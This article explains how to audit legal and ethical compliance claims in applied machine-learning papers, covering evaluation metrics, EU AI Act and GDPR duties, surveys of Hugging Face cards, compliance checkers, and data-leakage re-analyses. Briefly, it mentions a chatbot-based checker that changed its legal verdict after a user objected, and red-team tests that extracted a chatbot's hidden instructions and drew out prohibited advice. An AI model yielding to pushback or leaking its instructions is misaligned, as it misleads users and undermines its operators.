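# How applied AI papers support claims of legal and ethical compliance, and how to audit them

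## What a compliance claim says and how a model is tested

Applied machine-learning researchers build systems for particular jobs, such as predicting court rulings, finding disease in scans, ranking job applicants, removing personal details from records, and selecting military targets. Laws and professional codes govern all of these jobs, so papers about such systems often report performance and also state that the system obeys a law or meets an ethical standard, or that it helps its users to do so. These statements are compliance claims. Auditing one means working out what would have to be true for the claim to hold, and whether the evidence in the paper shows that it is true.

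In an invented example, a court publishes its judgments online, and rule R forbids it to publish any judgment from which a reader could identify a private party. A research team trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to flag judgments that still need redaction. Their paper states, "our classifier ensures compliance with rule R."

On the strongest reading, the sentence means that the system meets a measurable requirement: no identifying judgment goes online when the court relies on it. It could also mean that the developers followed a procedure the rule prescribes, such as writing a risk assessment before launch. Or it could mean only that the software helps the court's clerks to comply, while the clerks still decide what to publish. To support the measurable requirement, someone has to run the system on judgments and count the identifying ones it misses. A dated risk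 assessment is enough to support the claim about procedure. Supporting the claim about help requires comparing how many identifying judgments the clerks release with and without the tool. The classifier's score is not enough for this, since clerks may ignore its flags or stop reading the judgments it leaves unflagged.

### Outcome evidence and process evidence

Outcome evidence compares measurements of what a system does with what the standard requires. Process evidence shows that people took certain steps, such as holding workshops, keeping a risk register, or writing documentation. Many legal systems make a similar distinction between duties to achieve a result and duties to make a proper effort. Process evidence can support a claim to have met a duty of effort, but not a duty of result.

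The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains both sorts of requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed companies' duty to make their staff competent with AI. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Records of a suitable training course would do much to show compliance with that duty. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent it. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.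 Demonstrating this requires someone to try to get such images out of the system and count how often they succeed, because a list of installed filters doesn't show how well the filters work.

Process evidence easily takes the place of outcome evidence. One yes/no item in *Article 15*, a guide to the Act's accuracy duty from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A system that is wrong half the time passes that item if its error rate is documented. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed fourteen people in the EU who work on machine-learning systems or on their compliance, and found that teams tended to deal with data quality in reaction to audits. The interviewees wanted to know which steps, records and checks would count as sufficient evidence. Interviews with fourteen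 people recruited through professional networks and events cannot show how common this is, but the answers suggest that paperwork accumulates partly because teams expect auditors to ask for it.

Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) argue in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* that outcome evidence, such as a good value on a metric, can make it plausible that a system complies with the law but cannot show that it does. One of their examples is data minimisation, the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that an organisation should use no more personal data than its purpose needs. A team can measure this by adding data in steps, estimating how much performance improves, and stopping when the gain falls below a threshold. Compliance still depends on whether the threshold was sensible, how far the team anonymised or pseudonymised the data, and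 what purpose it had specified, and it remains uncertain until a court or regulator rules. Ethical standards differ, they argue, because no outside authority makes the final decision. Developers can choose a measure of fairness, argue for it, and call a model fair when it reaches a certain value.

The argument seems right for broad principles such as data minimisation, but it is weaker for rules whose violations can be counted. If R forbids publishing identifying judgments, a single one online is a breach, whatever else the court did. Measurements can therefore refute a compliance claim more easily than they can establish one. A careful paper would report how many identifying judgments the system let through and leave the question of compliance to a judge.

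### Training, validation and test sets

A model learns by adjusting internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The legal definitions of training, validation and testing data, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, follow ordinary practice. Developers use training data to fit the parameters. They use validation data to compare versions and to tune settings that training does not fit, such as the model's size or when to stop training. They use testing data for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before release. In the strict sense, a test set is data that developers keep out of every step of building the model and use only to measure it.

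A score on training data means little because a model can reach it by memorization alone. Suppose the court's classifier stored every training judgment with its label, then gave each judgment it was tested on the label of the most similar stored one. On the training set, it would find an exact copy of each judgment and score 100%. If the team had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, there would be no pattern to learn and the classifier would be right on about 50% of new judgments, but it would still score 100% on the training set.

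Validation scores are less misleading, but they are still inflated when a team uses them to choose a model. Suppose 20 versions of a model guess at random, independently of each other, on 100 validation cases split evenly between two classes. The average version scores about 50%, but the best of the 20 typically scores about 59%. If the team keeps that version and reports its 59%, the extra nine points are due to luck, and the version should score about 50% on new cases.

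A test set removes both illusions if it is kept separate from the data used to develop the model. Leakage raises the score again. It occurs when information that the model would not have in real use reaches it during development or testing. Even a test set without leakage usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on one court's data may not carry over to another court. To check whether it does, the team needs external validation, which is a test on data from another place, time or institution, ideally run by people who did not build the model. External validation is unrelated to the validation set.

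### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the team now runs the classifier on a test set of 100 judgments, 20 of which identify a private party. Those 20 are the positive cases. Counting the judgments by their true label and the classifier's output gives a four-cell table called the confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a party | 12 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
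| Identifies nobody | 6 false positives (FP) | 74 true negatives (TN) | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The usual metrics all come from these four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 86/100 = 86% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real positives that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 12/20 = 60% |
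| Specificity | Share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 74/80 = 92.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are really positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 12/18 = 66.7% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 24/38 = 63.2% |

F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class counts as positive. If the team treats the harmless judgments as positive, F1 becomes 148/162, or 91.4%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 77.3%. It gives the 20 identifying judgments as much weight as the other 80.

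An author could describe the same classifier with any of several numbers between 60% and 92.5%, depending on the metric. The choice of metric should follow from the rule. R forbids publishing identifying judgments, so sensitivity matters most, because it reflects the eight identifying judgments that the classifier missed and that would have gone online. Sensitivity is also the least certain figure, because it is based on only 20 cases. With 12 of 20 detected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

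The base rate is the share of cases that belong to the class of interest, which is 20% in this test set. Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of cases in each class. Even with 80 cases in one class and 20 in the other, a program that never flags anything is 80% accurate.

The target is what the law or the user cares about, and a proxy is a label or metric that developers measure in its place. Rule R's target is whether a reader could identify someone. If clerks labelled the judgments by checking whether a name remained, their labels are a proxy, and they miss a judgment that contains no name but mentions the only dentist in a small village. A classifier could match the clerks' labels perfectly and still let the court break the rule.

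### The legal standards

The **EU AI Act** places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. These include AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems in fields that the National Law Review lists, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. In the Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 9* requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the setting in which the system will work. *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but it does not set a number.

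These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did so partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, so a paper that claims "AI Act compliance" today has few agreed thresholds to test against. Many research prototypes may never come under the Act. It excludes systems that serve only scientific research, as well as research and development before a system reaches the market, under the scope provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A compliance claim about such a prototype is therefore a prediction that it would comply if the Act came to apply to it.

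**Anonymity under the GDPR.** Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, which gives papers a reason to claim that their data are anonymous. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, information is anonymous unless it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Following a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. If a hospital sends record excerpts without identifying details to an independent research institute, whether they are anonymous for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. If a firm analyses a retailer's customer records on the retailer's behalf, the answer for both depends on whether the retailer can identify its customers.

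The Board's three criteria are whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it with other data, or infer something from it. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. Anonymity therefore depends on both the dataset and who holds it, so a paper that reports only what its authors removed does not fully support a claim of anonymity. EU governments are negotiating changes to the GDPR, but White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they had agreed to keep its definition of personal data.

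**Erasure.** Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation delete their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. Anonymising a copy is not deletion, because the original may stay on file. Deleting one database row is not always enough either. Wang and Groth, summarising earlier research, say that deletions do not reliably reach derived features, caches and old training sets.

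**Disparate impact in US law.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows an employment discrimination case without proof of intent. A claimant must show that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and can still lose by refusing an effective alternative that does less harm. Federal guidelines from 1978 added the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, so the employer may have to show that the tool is job-related.

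Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, observed that audits of AI hiring tools focused on this ratio and rarely mentioned validation of the product. A tool that picks applicants at random would tend to pass such an audit. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it cannot repeal the statute.

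**International humanitarian law.** The principle of distinction requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction as binding customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy. Distinction applies to each attack, so a claim of compliance with it needs outcome evidence, especially of how often a system marks a civilian as a combatant. A completed Article 36 review shows that the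 state reviewed the weapon, but not how good the evidence in the review was. States seldom publish that evidence.

### Kinds of evidence about compliance claims

Researchers and journalists have examined compliance claims in several ways. Surveys of papers count how often authors offer a given type of evidence. This measures reporting, and a system may work well even if its paper does not show it. A re-analysis repeats a published test after correcting a suspected flaw, to find out how much of the score the flaw produced. It usually requires the original data or code, and papers whose authors share them may not be typical. Experiments vary one thing while holding others fixed and can isolate a cause, though under conditions that the experimenters chose. Observation of a deployed system gives results for real people, often with no comparison to what would have happened without the system.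 In warfare, outsiders depend mostly on case reports because armed forces keep their data secret. Case reports can establish that a failure happened if their sources are sound, but not how often such failures happen.

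## Surveys of how compliance claims are supported

### Statements on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and applications. Each item has its own repository, which the owner can describe in a public text called a repository card. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the cards of the public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, more than four million, and searched them for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and official number. Owners had good reason to mention the Act by then, because its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, had applied for a year. Since August, the European Commission had also been able to fine providers who ignored those duties.

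The search returned 2,000 cards. Two coders read every card and independently gave it one of six labels. They discarded 606 as irrelevant or not in English, including some that matched only because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000 of those on the platform. About 1,130 of them make a statement about compliance or responsibility.

Most of these statements are a sentence or a paragraph long. One owner writes that a licence supports responsible use "while ensuring compliance with applicable requirements", including those of the AI Act. Another has users "acknowledge that their use of this model is subject to applicable EU regulations". Neither statement cites a test or document that would let a reader check compliance, and a licence that binds users does not make the training data lawful.

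Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements are mostly about who is responsible and seldom about how anyone achieved compliance, but they base this on an impression from reading rather than a count. Their label covers both owners who claim to comply and owners who pass responsibility to users, and they did not record how many cards of either kind pointed to evidence. The share of compliance claims with some support is therefore unknown.

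Nine cards state that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner reasons that the model falls outside the rules for general-purpose models because its training took too little computation. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act, and duties that depend on a model's use can still apply to models outside this category.

Other users rarely challenge such statements. The coders found 41 discussions about the Act on the platform, 15 of which alleged a violation. One user started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them.

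Researchers can also check whether cards contain the information the Act requires, even if they don't mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. These items relate to Article 10, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, so many dataset owners may have had no duty to supply them. But anyone who builds a high-risk system on such a dataset will need the information.

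### What research papers measure

Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, reviewed 35 papers that apply large language models to city transport, for tasks such as forecasting traffic, timing traffic lights and dispatching vehicles. They turned the AI Act into a list of requirements and kept eight that researchers could address before deployment. They then scored every paper on each, from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (fully built into the system).

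| Requirement | Mean score of 35 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined accuracy metrics | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing of the model | 1.11 |
| Attack tests on the whole system | 1.09 |
| Measures to reduce systemic risk | 1.06 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | 1.00 |

Several of these scores look worse than they are because they cover duties that the Act places on model providers. The Act requires a training-data summary from the provider of a general-purpose model, not from researchers who use GPT-4o to forecast traffic. The duties on adversarial testing and systemic risk apply only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Research prototypes may fall outside the Act altogether, and Conti and colleagues do not report whether any of the 35 papers claimed to comply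 with it. The contrast between the first two rows is more informative, because accuracy and robustness would matter for a traffic-control system under any law. The researchers usually measured how well their systems worked on ordinary data and seldom tried to make them fail.

Conti and colleagues conclude in their review that isolated top scores of 5 prove compliance is technically feasible, and they report such a score for risk management. But their own paper-by-paper table contains no 5 for risk management. The only item they graded in that category was attack tests on the whole system, and its 35 scores are 33 ones, one 2 and one 3, which stands for a one-off test.

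The focus on accuracy is older than these systems. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data with the same distribution as the training data and 53 used other test data, with some using both. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, 26 gave error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty, and none contained a fairness analysis.

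Accuracy was the most common kind of metric, followed by F1 and related metrics. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that both give equal weight to false positives and false negatives. For the court in the invented example, publishing one judgment that identifies a private party would count no more than one unnecessary flag.

These 200 papers were mostly meant to test whether one learning method beats another, and test data from the same source can answer that. The same sort of evaluation becomes a problem when a developer relies on it to decide whether a system is fit for a hospital or a court. Since the sample came from general research conferences, it cannot show how often applied researchers do this. The mobility scores suggest that researchers in at least one applied field still do, with much newer models.

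### Explanations, private data and ethical machines

Authors who call a system explainable claim that people can understand why it produces its outputs, and only a study with people can test that directly. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", and read only the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

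That figure is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that none of the 18,001 unread papers contained a human study. The search looked for "human" or "user" directly before a word from a short list that didn't include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five included a user evaluation of its method.

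The papers that Suh and colleagues did read give firmer evidence. After removing 16 that were off topic, they found no human study in 109 of the remaining 237, although all of these papers used terms for human testing in their titles or abstracts. Some authors considered their method explainable by design, and others only compared its output with existing human labels. Where people did take part, the evidence was often weak. Thirteen papers did not state the number of participants, and many evaluations only involved asking people whether they found the method explainable.

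Privacy claims about synthetic medical data have a similar gap. Synthetic records imitate the statistical patterns of real patients and are meant to let hospitals share data without exposing anyone. But a generator can memorise patients, and its output can then reveal who was in the original data or what illness they had. Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, reviewed 73 studies published from 2018 to July 2024. Seventy measured whether the synthetic data were still useful. Sixty-seven aimed to protect privacy, but only 31 of those (46%) measured it.

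The numbers in the review's flow chart imply that 27 studies, or 40%, tested privacy. Either way, most authors assumed the privacy benefit without testing it. The true share is probably even lower, because Kaabachi and colleagues excluded 11 reports for having no evaluation.

Most of the privacy tests measured how closely the synthetic records resembled real ones. Experiments on such metrics have shown that an attacker can sometimes infer facts about patients even when the resemblance is low. Eight studies used differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise and mathematically limits what the output can reveal about any one person. Six of the eight ran no privacy test. Kaabachi and colleagues recommend testing even when differential privacy is used, because programming mistakes have broken such guarantees in practice. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health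 Research*, a later paper on cardiology, argues that no reliable method exists to certify synthetic data as anonymous, which leaves the data's status unclear under both the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Researchers in machine ethics try to build systems that make ethical decisions themselves. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 such systems, mostly built with older techniques such as logical rules. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as the example scenarios given for Arkin's 2007 design for military robots. About half of the others had a formal proof. A proof can show that a program follows its rules, but not that the rules are ethically right or that the program has recognised the situation correctly.

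Tolmeijer and colleagues also asked the creators of the systems they surveyed to check their classifications. Eighteen of the 45 creators contacted replied, and their replies changed the entries for four papers. This check makes it less likely that the survey missed an evaluation. The field lacked benchmarks and any consensus on the right output, so its researchers had a better excuse than those in the synthetic-data studies, who could have used existing privacy tests.

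### Online compliance checkers

In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) found from ten interviews and 15 survey replies that organisations often lack a routine for turning the AI Act's duties into requirements and evidence. Online compliance checkers offer a shortcut, in which a user typically answers questions about an AI system and receives a report on its risk class and resulting duties.

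*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 checkers, selected from 45 partly by popularity. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse a model's outputs or its documentation. The researchers filled in each questionnaire for six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and studied the 48 resulting reports.

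Ten of the 12 checkers cover prohibited practices, and ten cover the classification of high-risk systems. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which set duties on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's own checker does not cover these articles. A few questions can be enough to classify a system, but establishing its accuracy requires tests or records. Tao and colleagues also found no checker that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A report from a questionnaire is therefore mostly the user's description of the system, sorted into legal categories. One academic tool, COMPL-AI, comes closer to outcome evidence because it bases its scores on a model's benchmark results.

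The answers were sometimes inconsistent. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one chatbot classified a system as prohibited. Running on GPT-5, it classified the same system as high-risk, which was correct. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

The questionnaire reports were also vague. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text. The genres differ, and some caution is appropriate when the answer depends on facts the checker doesn't have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the conclusion.

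They warn that relying on the tools "may foster a false sense of compliance". This is plausible, but they did not observe any users. They also did not determine the correct legal answer for every case, so their study gives no error rate for the checkers.

### Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, present software for the part of the Act that most checkers leave out. They translate Articles 8 to 15 and the transparency duties in Article 50 into 43 automatic pass-or-fail checks. The checks run when a company releases or updates a system that generates text, and some continue while it operates. The software logs each result by article. They claim that it reproduces every finding of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour.

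Their main idea concerns vague legal standards. Since Article 15 sets no number for robustness, the company must declare one and record its reasons:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the robustness that the company claimed in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. With a baseline of 90%, a tolerated loss of 5 points and a floor of 80%, the system must withstand at least 85% of the test attacks. An auditor can dispute each part of this calculation, which makes it more open than a number hidden in a script. But a company that claims less robustness faces an easier test, down to the limit set by the floor. The test's strictness therefore depends heavily on the floor, for which no official standard exists yet.

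For the fairness check, the software sends the chatbot the same request many times while changing a detail such as the user's implied age or gender. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious and how specific they are. The system passes if none of them shows a statistically significant difference. Small samples make real differences harder to detect, so a company can improve its chances of passing by sending fewer requests. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features will miss other forms of bias.

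The software was tried on two deployed systems. One was a chatbot for regulated advice that answered 12,000 queries a day from a collection of 84,000 documents. The other wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. Some of the results are useful evidence about outcomes. When staff rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks, its rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed the chatbot.

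Other results are hard to interpret because Paul and Nandy leave out the declared numbers on which their method depends. They report that 23% of test attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% drew out prohibited advice, and that both figures "exceeded" the threshold. But the threshold in their formula is a minimum for attacks withstood, not a maximum for attacks that succeed, and they do not state its value. They also judge the company's daily review of 50 answers far too small to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. If this means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers would be enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the review would need about 370.

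The main evidence for the software is the comparison with the manual audit. A team of lawyers and engineers had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing system, and the software found all 12. This is a sensitivity of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is about 76%. Even this interval assumes that the findings are independent, although they come from only two systems.

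The software's specificity is unknown because Paul and Nandy did not run it on a compliant system or report how many of its flags were wrong. Software that failed every system on every check would also have reproduced all 12 findings. Measuring specificity would require testing the software on systems that independent auditors had found compliant.

It is also unclear how independent the two sets of findings were. The paper does not explain who chose the auditors, or whether the people who wrote the checks already knew the audit's results. Paul and Nandy list seven gaps between the Act and generative AI before describing the software, and the chatbot's eight problems include at least one example of every gap. The match could be this close because the auditors worked from the same list, or because the authors designed the checks around this chatbot.

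Several of the 12 findings were not breaches of the law. Paul and Nandy classify the marketing system as limited-risk, but three of its four problems concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. They also call three findings across the two systems "penalty-triggering", but two of these fall under the postponed high-risk rules. The third was a missing machine-readable mark on generated content, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add one.

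The saving in labour is for the chatbot alone. Its manual audit took 72 hours and the software took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. Paul and Nandy do not say whether the 18 hours include adapting the checks to the company's systems. Their comparison makes it plausible that software can collect audit evidence faster than people can. It cannot show that a system which passes complies with the Act, and they acknowledge that "a passing pipeline certifies only the criteria encoded".

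### What surveys cannot see

A survey's results depend on the coders, the people who read and label the material. Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Only one of the seven surveys reports it.

| Survey | Material coded | Coding | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 2,000 cards, 73 discussions, 1,259 change notes | Two independent coders, then discussion | Kappa 0.91, 0.79 and 0.89 |
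| Conti and colleagues | 35 papers | Not described | Not reported |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 200 papers | Authors agreed on labels and divided the papers | Not reported |
| Suh and colleagues | 253 papers | Three scorers per paper, then discussion | Not reported |
| Kaabachi and colleagues | 73 studies | Two authors settled disputes over which studies to include | Not reported |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 49 papers | Two or three assessors, then discussion | Not reported |
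| Tao and colleagues | 12 checkers, 48 reports | Two independent coders, then discussion | Not computed |

The omission matters little for a plain fact, such as whether a paper has error bars. It matters more for the mobility review, where a scorer had to decide whether a paper had assessed a threat or merely acknowledged it. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that a label is useful, as the broad category in the Hugging Face study shows.

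Surveys also miss evidence that authors did not publish. A hospital may have tested its synthetic data for an ethics board and left the result out of the article, and a company may handle compliance through its lawyers and never mention it on Hugging Face. Missing evidence is a good reason to reject a claim as unsupported, but it does not prove that the system breaks the law.

Keyword searches can also miss evidence of compliance. A model's owner can publish a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, both of which the Act requires from providers of general-purpose models, without naming the Act. The search by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would miss that owner, along with anyone who wrote in German or Spanish or restricted access to a repository. It would count an owner who wrote "complies with the EU AI Act" and did nothing else. To tell these two owners apart, someone has to examine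 the documents or test the model, as researchers have done for some papers with leaked test data and for the prediction of court decisions.

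## Re-analyses of models tested on data they had already seen

Most authors who evaluate an applied system report its accuracy on a test set. Several research teams have repeated such tests and found that much of the score came from leakage, meaning that the model had already seen some of the test data. A model can get a high score this way without learning anything it could apply to new data.

The classifier in the earlier coin-toss example, which gave each judgment the label of the most similar stored one, was a nearest-neighbour classifier. It scored 100% on judgments it had stored and about 50% on new ones. Now suppose that it faces a test set of 200 judgments, and that 40 of them are also in the training set because the court posted them twice. The classifier gets those 40 right, plus about 80 of the other 160, and scores 60%. More generally, let *d* be the share of test cases with a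 copy in the training data, and *a* the model's accuracy on cases that are really new. A model with perfect memory then scores

score = d + (1 − d) × a = a + d × (1 − a)

The inflation, d × (1 − a), grows with the share of test cases that have copies in the training data, and it is largest for the models least accurate on new cases. If 20% of the test cases have copies, a model that guesses correctly half the time gains ten percentage points, while a model that is right about 95% of new cases gains only one.

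### Eight types of leakage

Copies of test data in the training set are only one form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the errors that reviewers had found in 17 fields into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
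| | Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps or add copies of rare cases before splitting the data |
| | Joint feature selection | They use the test cases when choosing the model's inputs |
| | Duplicates | The same case is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | An input gives away the answer or would not exist yet in real use |
| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | The model trains on later cases and predicts earlier ones |
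| | Dependent samples | The same person supplies data to both sets |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out hard cases or comes from one place only |

Sampling bias is leakage only in a loose sense, because it doesn't give the model any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates scores. In one of their examples, researchers predicting autism dropped the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The resulting score is a poor guide to how the model would perform in a clinic that has to assess everyone who comes in.

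### Copies of rare cases

Researchers predicting preterm birth have few positive cases. A public database of electrical recordings from the uterus covers 300 pregnancies, of which 38 ended before 37 weeks and 262 at term. To stop a model from predicting "term" every time, many researchers oversample, adding copies or close imitations of the rare cases until the classes are about equal. This is sound if they first split the data into training and test sets, then add copies only to the training set. If they add them before the split, copies of the same record end up in both sets.

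Suppose that each preterm record appears seven times, giving 266 preterm records against 262 term ones, and that a random fifth of the enlarged dataset becomes the test set. The chance that all six copies of a preterm test record also land in the test set, leaving none in the training set, is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore gets nearly every preterm record right, even if the recordings contain no information about birth. In that case, a term record, which has no copies, is equally likely to have any of about 209 term records or 38 different preterm ones as its nearest neighbour, so the classifier gets it right about 85% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 92%. If the researchers had split the data before enlarging it, the same classifier would have found only about one preterm case in eight.

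Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, ran a similar test on 10,000 random points, a tenth of which they labelled positive at random. They used SMOTE, a common method that creates artificial cases between real cases of the rare class. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

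Vandewiele and colleagues then found 24 published machine-learning studies that used the preterm database, and considered only three sound. Eight had used a selected subset of the records, two had cut recordings into segments that could fall in both the training and test sets, and 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. The team rebuilt the models from these 11 studies. Seven of the studies had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99, while the other four had reported accuracies between 83% and 97%. The rebuilt models came close to these scores when oversampling preceded the split, but all 11 AUCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.62 when it followed the split.

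The order of steps in the original studies is inferred from this match, since the team worked from the papers' descriptions. But they filled in missing details as favourably as they could, and small differences in method would hardly explain a drop of 0.3 or more. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a quicker way to expose the same flaw, using arithmetic on the published scores. The mistake also occurs outside medicine. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a customer-churn dataset, cites a replication on credit-card fraud data.

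### Inputs that give away the answer

Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Splitting the data correctly doesn't fix this, because that input can reveal the diagnosis in both the training and test sets. Detecting the problem requires knowing what each input means and when it becomes available.

Researchers can easily miss this problem when they use hospital billing codes. Staff finalise the codes after a patient has left, so a model that predicts death during a stay could not have the final codes in time. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict these deaths from the codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from a public database of one hospital. Each model reached an AUC of about 0.97, higher than published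 models that also used many other kinds of patient data. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor, starting with those cited most often per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40%) used its diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. They did not rerun those 37 models without the codes, so it is unknown how much the codes inflated each model's results. A model that relied mostly on blood pressure and laboratory values might perform almost as well without them, but it still could not run as published, because the codes would not exist yet when the prediction was made.

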